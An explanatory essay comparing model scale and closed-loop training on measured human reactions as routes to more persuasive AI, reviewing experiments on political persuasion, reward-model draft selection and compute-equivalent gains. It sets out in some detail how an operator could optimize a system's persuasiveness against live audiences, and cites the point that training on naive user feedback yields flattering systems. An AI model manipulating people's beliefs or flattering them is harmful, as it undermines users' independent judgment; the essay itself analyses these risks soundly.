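# Model scale or optimization against live human responses: which makes stronger AI persuaders?

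## What are the two routes, and how can their strength be compared?

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, today usually a large language model, to change what people believe or do. A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text how to continue any text it receives, which enables it to write a campaign leaflet or argue one side of a debate. Such a system can become more persuasive by two routes. Its developers can build a bigger model and expect it to persuade better as its general ability rises. Or someone can test the system's messages on real people, measure their reactions, and adjust it towards whatever persuaded them. A company can do both to the same model, but the two routes require different resources, and it matters which adds more persuasive power.

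If scale drives persuasion, the strongest persuaders will belong to whoever can pay for the largest training runs, so computing power is the thing to track. If feedback drives it, the scarce resource is a large audience to test on and a way to record what people do. Advertisers, social platforms, large campaigns and the makers of popular chatbots already have both. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that large returns to scale would favour the powerful actors who control the biggest models, while large returns to specialised training could make a small open model that runs on a laptop an effective persuader.

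### Scale and persuasive effect

Pre-training is usually the most expensive stage of making a language model. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) while an algorithm keeps adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Model scale means the compute used in this stage, which a common rule of thumb puts at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The smallest model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested had 0.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, which makes 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. Llama 3 405B, the largest open model in their experiments, had 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so it used about 5,000 times as much compute. Because the range is so wide, researchers compare models in factors of ten.

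Researchers measure persuasion with randomized tests, which assign people by chance either to meet the persuader or to join a control group, so that the two groups differ on average in nothing else. People are poor judges of what convinced them, and a before-and-after comparison mixes the message's influence with everything else that shifts an answer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, British adults rated their agreement with political statements, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such tests of American campaign videos, in which the control group watched a public service announcement on a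 subject such as smoking or texting while driving.

These effects are average changes, measured in percentage points (pp) on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 10pp could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that a fifth of the people moved fifty and the rest didn't move. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

### The closed loop

Post-training is any training after the first stage. One form is fine-tuning, which continues training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations that went well. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score highly. Human scores are slow to collect, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from past reactions how well a new message will do. The reward model can supply the scores during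 training. It can also filter messages through best-of-k selection, in which the system drafts k messages and sends the one the reward model rates highest.

Closed-loop optimization against live human responses puts these parts into a cycle:

1. The system produces messages.
2. Real people see them, ideally alongside a randomized control group.
3. The operator records a reaction, such as a survey answer, a click or a purchase.
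4. The operator changes the system towards what worked.
5. The changed system produces new messages, and the cycle starts again.

A loop differs from ordinary training on a dataset because it returns to the start to collect new reactions. Old records only cover how people reacted to old messages. Once the system changes, it may write messages that aren't in those records, and the operator can only learn whether they work from new reactions.

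Many systems learn only once, from data already collected. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model on 56,283 recorded conversations, used it to choose among 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and measured the result. An operator who works in repeated batches would then retrain on the new conversations, release the updated system and collect more. With continuous updating, the batches are so small that almost every reaction affects what the next person sees. The simplest case is a bandit, a test that shifts traffic towards the better-performing options while it is still running.

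Faster updating may not add much. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) calculates the expected losses for a retailer deciding whether to mail customers a catalogue. Choosing at random would forgo 30.75% of the profit available under perfect knowledge. A single well-sized test followed by a full rollout would forgo 1.68%, and a bandit, which keeps updating as results arrive, would forgo 0.57%. The single test therefore captured nearly all the benefit. But that retailer had two fixed options, and a system that writes new messages after every batch has more to gain from another round.

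Loops also differ in what they change. An advertiser choosing among ten finished videos can do no better than the best of the ten. An operator whose system generates text can also rewrite the system's instructions or filter its drafts through a reward model, without changing the underlying model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, so its behaviour may shift even on subjects that nobody tested. Results from one kind of loop are therefore weak evidence about another, as when a disappointing test of ten ads is used to judge reinforcement learning on millions of chats.

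A chatbot can answer a person's objections during a conversation, but its weights stay fixed and nothing carries over to the next person. In a closed loop, one group's reactions change what the next group reads. Conversation still makes a chatbot considerably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 2.94pp more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 3.60pp more, though a nine-minute exchange also has room for more argument than 200 words do. Giving the model information about the individual, or training it on such information, added only 0.43pp on average.

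Concern about such loops predates most of the evidence. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes published *Risks from AI persuasion*, a post that drew heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. Barnes argued that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well because each attempt is short and developers can easily gather feedback in bulk, by testing ads or by paying people to chat and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute chats. A company that trains on naive customer feedback, rewarding whatever pleases users at the time, will tend to get a system that tells users what they want to hear, even if nobody intends it. Barnes advised against fine-tuning models that way.

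Barnes was far from certain in the post, noting that evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people, and that what someone says they believe right after a chat may be neither sincere nor lasting. Barnes defined "highly competent" persuasion as having about an even chance of getting a forewarned person to trust the AI above other sources for at least the next few days. Barnes gave it a 15% chance of becoming feasible at least a year before AI that can plan over long horizons, and called such figures "very made-up numbers". Researchers still dispute whether anyone can optimize persuasion to a useful degree.

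### What picking the winner adds

For the simplest loop, one round of choosing among K messages, a short formula gives the expected benefit. Suppose the true effects of the messages spread around their average with a standard deviation of t, and a test measures each effect with a standard error of s. The operator deploys the message with the best result. On average, its true effect beats that of a randomly chosen message by about

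gain ≈ E(K) × t × t/√(t² + s²)

where E(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Measured results vary because of both real differences between messages and noise, so their total spread is √(t² + s²), and the best result is E(K) times that spread above the average. Real differences account for only a share t²/(t² + s²) of the variance, so only that share of the lead remains when new people see the message. Multiplying the lead by this share gives the formula. For K = 2, it matches the expression that Feit and Berman derived for the extra profit per customer from a test with two equal groups.

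With ten messages, a true spread of 1pp and an error of 1pp, E(10) is 1.54, the fraction is 0.71, and the gain is about 1.1pp. The operator's own test would show the winner 2.2pp ahead of the average message, but half of that lead would be luck. If all the messages were equally good, the whole lead would be luck. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the calculation for this case by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who described the problem in 2006. With ten equally good options, the apparent winner looks 1.54 standard errors better than it is.

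*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes bias in the winner's estimated effect from regret, the loss from not deploying the truly best option. In the example, the test overstates the winner's effect by about 1.09pp. The best of the ten messages would have gained 1.54pp on average, which is 0.45pp more than the winner, and that difference is the regret. Retesting the winner on new people exposes the bias, but reducing regret requires a better test, with more people or less noise.

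| Messages tested (K) | E(K) | Gain if t = 1pp, s = 1pp | Gain if t = 1pp, s = 3pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40pp | 0.18pp |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09pp | 0.49pp |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32pp | 0.59pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77pp | 0.79pp |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.94pp | 0.87pp |

Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates E(K), which rises slowly with K. Going from 10 messages to 100 raises the gain by only 63% if the error stays the same, which requires ten times as many people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, an error of 1pp requires 900 people per message, and an error of 3pp requires 100. Testing 10 messages on 900 people each requires 9,000 people and gains 1.1pp. Testing 200 messages on 100 people each requires 20,000 people but gains only 0.9pp.

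The spread t matters even more, and a larger sample does not increase it. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the spread in campaign ads' effects on vote choice at 1.42pp in 2018, 0.47pp in the down-ballot races of 2020 and 0.34pp in that year's presidential race. The article's text rounds the 2018 figure to 1.5pp, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4pp. With ten ads and an error of 1pp, the 2018 spread yields a gain of 1.8pp and the presidential one about 0.17pp. The presidential spread is about a quarter of the 2018 spread, but its gain is less than a tenth as large, because when t is small the ads differ less and the best one is harder to identify.

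The same formula applies to best-of-k selection. The fraction t/√(t² + s²) is the correlation between measured and true effects, so for a reward model we can replace it with the correlation between the model's predictions and real opinion change. Going from 12 candidates to 20, the two values Hackenburg and colleagues used, raises E(k) by 15%, from 1.63 to 1.87. Doubling the reward model's correlation with real opinion change would double the gain.

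The formula assumes that the messages' effects follow a bell curve. If a few messages are far better than the rest, testing many of them improves results more than the table suggests. The formula also compares the winner with a randomly chosen message, so a team whose usual message is already good gains less. Finally, it covers only one round. Over several rounds, the gains add up only while new candidates differ from one another as much as the first ones did, so a system that keeps producing slight variations on its last winner will eventually have too little variation to select from.

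### Compute-equivalent gain

The benefit of scale is measured in percentage points per factor of ten in compute, and the benefit of a loop in percentage points per round. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a given technique. To calculate it, one measures the performance of a model trained with compute C, first without the technique and then with it, and estimates the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved result. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

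Converting a persuasion gain into equivalent compute requires an estimate of the returns to scale. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 1.59pp per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. A technique that adds g percentage points is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(g/1.59). The 1.1pp gain in the ten-message example gives a factor of about 5, with a range of 3 to 10 across the interval. A 3pp gain gives a factor of about 77, with a range of 26 to over 600. Because small uncertainty about the returns to scale produces very large uncertainty about the equivalent compute, reports should always give the percentage-point gain alongside the factor.

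The unit also holds only for one task and one family of models. Most techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute on some benchmark, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training. The most uneven gains came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned using human examples and a reward model of human preferences. Its gain was above 3,900 for following instructions but zero on many other language tests. Training on human reactions could likewise make a model very good at changing opinions in ten-minute political chats but no better at selling insurance.

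This unit makes it possible to test the claim that live feedback makes "far stronger" persuaders than scale does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training added more than scale did, but "far stronger" is a stricter standard than "more", and their post-training did not use a live feedback loop. A proper test would start from one model and compare a version trained with live feedback against larger models from the same family trained without it. Both would face new people and new issues in the same format, with a second measurement some weeks later. One reasonable threshold is a compute-equivalent gain of 100, with the whole interval above it. At the estimated returns to scale, that is an advantage of about 3.2pp over the starting model. It is also roughly two steps of the size reported between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, each about tenfold. Another threshold would work as well, provided the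 researchers set it before they see the results.

However, the two routes can differ in cost even when they use the same amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. At the rate in *Risks from AI persuasion*, that would pay for 15 million ten-minute chats. The cost of optimizing against live human responses also depends heavily on who does it, because a company whose users already talk to its chatbot every day doesn't have to pay participants.

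## How much more persuasive does a larger model become?

The first large test of model size used short written messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models each write three messages on each of ten American policy issues, for a total of 720. They tested the messages on 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. Some participants read an AI-written message of about 150 to 250 words, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group gave their opinions without reading anything. The researchers lightly fine-tuned all the open models in the same way to follow instructions, so that size would be the main difference between them.

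Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but each further gain required a much bigger model. The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of an average-sized model at 5.77 percentage points (pp). Each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26pp (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87), which is 0.87pp per doubling and 2.90pp per tenfold increase. Gaining 2.90pp therefore takes 9 billion more parameters when starting from 1 billion, but 900 billion more when starting from 100 billion.

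Hackenburg and colleagues went further and argued that the persuasiveness of static messages was close to a ceiling. Their logarithmic curve has no ceiling and predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by about 4.7pp. Yet Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which they assumed had at least 300 billion, were not significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B. The likely reason for this mismatch is that the smallest models often failed at the basic task. The researchers scored every message on whether it was coherent, on topic and on the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, while the two commercial models had perfect scores. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasion significantly. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't predict it either.

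So scale mostly improved competence, and a model that already writes a competent 200-word argument may gain little from being larger. The result is weaker because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. They also trained none of the models to persuade, and noted that such training might raise the ceiling on persuasiveness.

### Scale in conversation

A conversation gives a model more opportunity to use its knowledge. In the Levers experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political positions. They ran three rounds of 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Some people took part more than once, so the total of 76,977 represents 42,357 individuals.

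Participants rated a position before and after a conversation of 2 to 10 turns and received their fixed fee even if they left after the second turn. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight prompts, seven of which described a way to persuade, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values.

The researchers contacted participants again a month after the first round. GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.80pp to 3.17pp in one set of conversations (36% remained) and from 8.99pp to 3.75pp in another (42% remained). Among people who had only read a message by GPT-4o, the effect had fallen from 6.05pp to 3.00pp. The lead of conversation over a static message had shrunk from almost 3pp to less than 0.2pp. A larger model's lead over a smaller one might fade in the same way, but the follow-up analysis covered only GPT-4o.

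To isolate scale, the researchers took ten open models and fine-tuned each on the same 100,000 ordinary chat conversations. None of this training aimed at persuasion. The results from the first round were:

| Model | Pre-training compute (operations) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.24pp |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.68pp |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.07pp |
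| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.44pp |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 4.89pp |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.24pp |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.35pp |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.26pp |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.95pp |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.70pp |

Most of these estimates have standard errors of 0.5pp to 0.6pp, so small reversals such as the one between the 7B and 14B models are probably noise. With post-training held constant, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83pp, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.25. Across all models, including commercial ones, it added 1.59pp, the figure used above to convert persuasion gains into compute. The largest model in the table was seven times as persuasive as the smallest, so size made a large difference. When the University of Oxford (2025) wrote in its announcement that "Model size isn't the main driver" of persuasion, it was comparing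 size with other techniques.

Much of that rise came early, however. The two models with about 7.5 × 10²³ operations averaged 6.3pp. For each tenfold increase in compute, persuasion rose by about 2.5pp up to that point and by about 1.4pp from there to Llama 3 405B. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, for the open models, a curve predicted left-out models better than a straight line, by 2.48 units of predictive accuracy with a standard error of 1.33. They judged this too uncertain and kept the straight line. That choice is defensible, but the resulting estimate of 1.83pp may be too high for the next tenfold increase.

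The static-message results look closer to the conversation results once both are in the same units. If the number of training tokens stays fixed, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute, and the static slope is 2.90pp per tenfold increase in compute. If the tokens grow in step with the parameters, ten times the compute allows only about 3.2 times the parameters, and the slope is 1.45pp. The conversation slopes lie between these values. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that conversation might have greater returns to scale than static messages, but the slopes alone don't show this. The evidence for it comes from the largest models. A 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched the commercial leaders in static messages but trailed Llama 3 405B by 3.3pp in conversation.

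### Why the commercial models show a flatter line

Among models with their developers' own post-training, the Levers slope was only 0.32pp per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. These models differ in much more than compute, because OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba each post-train in their own undisclosed ways. If a smaller model's post-training happens to make it more persuasive, the slope flattens even if greater scale helps as much as ever. The small slope therefore doesn't show that scale has stopped working for the most advanced models.

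The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 11.76 percentage points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok-3, although GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5.5 times as much compute and Grok-3 12 times as much. These compute figures are uncertain. The one for GPT-4.5 rests on industry insiders' suggestion that it used about ten times as much as GPT-4, and random errors in such estimates tend to pull a fitted slope towards zero. The commercial models' compute also varies by a factor of only about 360, compared with 5,000 for the open models.

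Each tenfold increase in compute adds the slope once, so a hundredfold increase adds it twice. Hackenburg and colleagues started from 10.6pp, their estimate for the frontier models of May 2025, and the table applies each slope to that baseline. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the slope.

| Slope taken from | Effect at 10× compute | Effect at 100× compute | 95% interval at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
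| All models (1.59pp) | 12.2pp | 13.8pp | 12.7 to 14.9pp |
| Open models, identical post-training (1.83pp) | 12.4pp | 14.3pp | 13.4 to 15.1pp |
| Developers' own post-training (0.32pp) | 10.9pp | 11.2pp | 8.2 to 14.3pp |

Even the steepest slope gives a gain of only 3.7pp, about a third of the baseline, for a hundredfold increase in scale. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5pp apart. The extrapolation assumes that the trend stays linear well beyond the range of the models used to fit it, and the bend among the open models is a reason to doubt that.

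### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that any persuasive advantage of larger models comes from packing in more information. They measured information density by having GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in each conversation. On a sample of messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30pp more persuasion, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. At that rate, the persuasive gain from a tenfold increase in compute is about the same as that from five extra claims.

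The most effective prompt told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It was 2.29 percentage points more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, so a few sentences of prompting added roughly as much persuasion as a 28-fold increase in compute. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models.

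This would help explain why size matters more in conversation than in short messages. A 200-word message holds only a handful of claims, so a larger model can use little of its extra knowledge. But the experiments randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone or structure. There may also be a limit to adding claims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff worked on the Levers experiments, suggests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models making more and more claims may run out of reliably accurate ones.

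Newer models complicate the picture further. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They copied the information prompt from the Levers experiments exactly. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. (These points are changes in the share of people who support a policy, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a 0–100 scale.)

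Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing explicit sources and numbers had no detectable association with opinion change. Calls to action, such as urging the person to phone a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them heavily when given only the plain instruction. These are correlations, and a chatbot may well suggest a phone call because the person already seems convinced. The drop for GPT-5, however, comes from a randomized comparison, so asking for more facts does not reliably make a model more persuasive, even if information density explains much of what happened with early-2025 models.

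### General-purpose models against expert humans

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared current models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. It reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Participants talked with either a human or an AI, without being told which, while a control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

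The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The third experiment included 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

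| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7pp | 8.2pp |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2pp | 5.6pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3pp | 4.6pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7pp | 4.1pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9pp | 5.9pp |

In the first two experiments, the average effect for AI was 13.9 percentage points. The highest estimated effect for any individual person was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater.

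The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years, and could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. By a follow-up in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

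The AI's advantage in the attitude experiments depended on speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the models sent 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human speed and length, the difference between the models and coached debaters was 0.0pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limit cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2pp, or about 0.17pp per claim removed. The figure in the Levers experiments was higher, at 0.30pp per claim, which suggests that each further claim adds less once a conversation already contains many.

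The researchers got these results with six commercial models that were not built for persuasion (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20), steering them with prompts alone. The information prompt they reused in the attitude experiments came from earlier testing on people, but they did not train the models on anyone's reactions. An operator can therefore get better-than-expert persuasion in text without optimizing the model against live human responses.

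The models' lead over humans isn't necessarily due to scale. The models lost 4.2pp under the speed limit, and at the Levers slope, a gain of that size would take about 440 times as much compute. A small model also types far faster than a debater, so part of the lead would probably remain with a much smaller model, though the experiments did not include one. The tie under the speed limit is better evidence of general ability, because the models matched coached champions without the advantage of writing more.

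### What "scale" means in a commercial model

The expert comparison offers only weak evidence that newer commercial models are more persuasive than older ones, as they should be if scale were still driving persuasion. In the newsletter *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Claude's developer Anthropic, summarized the ranking as Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 at the top, followed by a group that includes both GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4. The paper describes Opus 4.6 as the consistently best performer. A model's developer seems to matter at least as much as its generation.

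Chen and colleagues found a similar ranking in both experiments, with Claude first, GPT and Gemini in the middle, and Grok generally last. Their data also suggest that newer models may be more persuasive than older ones. Grok 4 was in both experiments, so the other developers' older and newer models can be compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. GPT went from 1.0 point behind with GPT-4.1 to 3.8 ahead with GPT-5, and Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9. The comparison is rough because the models always argued against people's existing views in the second experiment but not in the first.

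Neither of these 2026 papers varies compute while holding post-training fixed, so neither provides a new estimate of how much persuasiveness rises with compute in current models. A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in pre-training compute, data and the amount of post-training, so when it is more persuasive, nobody outside the company can tell which change was responsible.

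Qwen1.5-72B appeared twice in the Levers experiments, with the same pre-training compute each time. Its effect was 6.26pp with the researchers' basic chat tuning and 8.68pp in Alibaba's own chat version. At the pooled slope, it would take about a 33-fold increase in compute to add the same 2.4pp. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.6pp, though, so the true gap could be as small as 1pp. Alibaba's general post-training seems to have added more persuasion than a tenfold increase in compute would have. In the static-message experiment, however, light tuning on 10,000 examples was enough to match Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B. Good general post-training may help mainly when a model has to keep up a conversation.

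In general post-training, developers commonly use people's ratings of answers to train chatbots, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The raters judge whether an answer is good, not whether it changed their minds, but they may well prefer answers that sound convincing. Some of the persuasive power that seems to come from scale could therefore come from optimization against human responses. The slope of 1.83pp avoids this problem because every model behind it had the same post-training. Post-training can differ between commercial generations, so the gap between them can't be counted as a return to scale alone.

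## How much does training on measured opinion change add?

For the second and third Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used opinion change as the training signal instead of ratings of the answers. Their first experiment, which ended in January 2025, had produced 56,283 persuasive conversations, with a rating of the person's opinion before and after each one. They used these data to train a judge that picks replies and, separately, to train the persuader to imitate successful conversations. They tested both methods in new conversations in an experiment that began in March 2025, and the judge alone in another that began in April.

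### How the training worked

The judge was a reward model, which the researchers made from GPT-4o and used as follows:

1. They cut each recorded conversation into partial conversations: the first turn alone, the first two turns, and so on.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to read a partial conversation and predict its persuasive impact by the end.
3. They also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person gave the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the person rated the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. These side tasks discourage a model from memorizing quirks of its training examples.
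4. In each new conversation, the persuader drafted 12 replies at every turn (20 in the April experiment). The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This method doesn't change the persuader's weights. Conversations averaged seven turns, so a typical participant in the March experiment saw 7 of 84 drafted replies.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model itself. The researchers first dropped all conversations with models that had been less persuasive than a static message written by GPT-4o. For the rest, they predicted each person's final rating from the initial rating, the issue, and traits such as age, ideology and trust in AI. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the open models to imitate 9,270 of them.

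Selecting the top quarter of conversations by measured opinion change is a noisy way to find persuasive ones. The standard errors in the March experiment imply that final ratings still varied by about 15 points from person to person after adjustment for the initial rating. If the true persuasiveness of the conversations had a standard deviation of 2pp, the selection formula implies that the top quarter would be only about 0.3pp more persuasive than average. The rest of their lead would come from chance or from people who were easy to persuade. A reward model learns from the same noisy ratings, but it fits one pattern to all 56,283 conversations, including the failures, which can average out much of the noise.

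### Results on open and commercial models

In the March experiment, the researchers tested every combination of the reward model and fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. The reward model added 2.32pp on average (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75), and fine-tuning added 0.26pp (−0.17 to 0.69), which is not significant. Combining them had no detectable extra benefit. For the commercial models, they tested only the reward model.

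| Model | Experiment | Effect without reward model | Effect with reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | March | 5.93pp | 8.97pp | +3.04pp |
| Llama 3.1 405B | March | 7.64pp | 9.76pp | +2.12pp |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 8.38pp | 8.09pp | −0.29pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | March | 8.55pp | 8.40pp | −0.15pp |
| GPT-4.5 | March | 11.44pp | 11.50pp | +0.06pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | April | 8.62pp | 8.89pp | +0.27pp |
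| Grok-3 | April | 9.05pp | 9.66pp | +0.61pp |
| GPT-4.5 | April | 10.51pp | 11.78pp | +1.27pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | April | 11.76pp | 12.74pp | +0.98pp |

On the commercial models, the reward model had no detectable effect in March (−0.08pp, interval −1.05 to 0.88) and a small one in April (+0.80pp, 0.33 to 1.26). The combined estimate is 0.63pp. The April experiment used 20 drafts per turn instead of 12, but that should raise a gain by only about 15%. The March comparison had less than a quarter as many participants, and the two results could both be estimates of the same small effect.

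Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. Under the selection formula, dividing each gain by E(k) gives a rough estimate of the spread in the drafts' true persuasiveness multiplied by the reward model's accuracy in ranking them. This is 1.42pp for the open models and 0.43pp for the commercial models in April. The calculation can't separate the two factors, so the reward model may also have been worse at telling good commercial drafts from very good ones.

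Another possible reason is that the open models had more room to improve. They had only the researchers' basic chat tuning, whereas the commercial models had been through their developers' full post-training. For Qwen1.5-72B, Alibaba's full chat training added about 2.4pp over the basic tuning, almost exactly what the reward model added to the Llama models. If both mainly reduce the number of weak replies, an operator who already has one will gain little from the other.

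The experiments also don't show how much of the gain on open models came from training on human reactions. GPT-4o is a capable judge of arguments even without this training, and it was choosing among drafts by weaker or more lightly trained models. Neither experiment tested how well an ordinary GPT-4o would do at picking from the same 12 drafts. The 2.32pp gain therefore combines the effect of using a strong judge with the effect of training it on 56,283 measured conversations, and the effect of the training alone could be much smaller.

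### What the 51% refers to

The study's abstract states that post-training boosted persuasiveness by as much as 51%, without naming the comparison. The figure matches the table's row for Llama 3.1 8B, where persuasiveness rose from 5.93pp to 8.97pp with the reward model. In the text, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the same result as a rise from about 6pp to 9pp. The other comparisons of models with and without the reward model show much smaller gains, of 28% for Llama 3.1 405B, 32% for the two open models together and about 6% for the commercial ones.

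Even for the 8B model, 51% is probably an overestimate. The experiment also measured the reward model's benefit on the fine-tuned version of the same model, where the effect rose 35%, from 6.72pp to 9.07pp. The largest of several noisy gains tends to overstate the true gain, as the winner's result does in an ad test.

Summaries of the study often omit this context. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) credits the 51% to targeted post-training "including supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling", although fine-tuning alone had no significant effect. Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a news release from the publisher of *Science*, attributes the 51% to post-training in general. The measured gain for a leading commercial model was 0.63pp on a baseline of 9.8pp,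 but a reader of these summaries could easily conclude that anyone can make such a model 50% more persuasive.

With the reward model, the 8B model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an estimated 50 times as much pre-training compute, but it remained about 2.5pp behind GPT-4.5. The reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o that scored 12 drafts at every turn. So although the persuader could run on a laptop, the complete system could not, and OpenAI could have cut off access to the reward model at any time. The experiments did not test whether a small open model could score drafts nearly as well, which is important for who can use this method.

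### The gain in units of compute

At the pooled slope of 1.59pp per tenfold increase in compute, the 2.32pp gain is equivalent to using 10^(2.32/1.59), or 29, times the compute. At 1.83pp, the slope for open models with identical post-training, it is equivalent to about 18 times. The second slope is the better match because the Llama models had that same basic post-training. The uncertainty in that slope gives a range of 11 to 43 times, which is a large gain for a method that needs no new pre-training.

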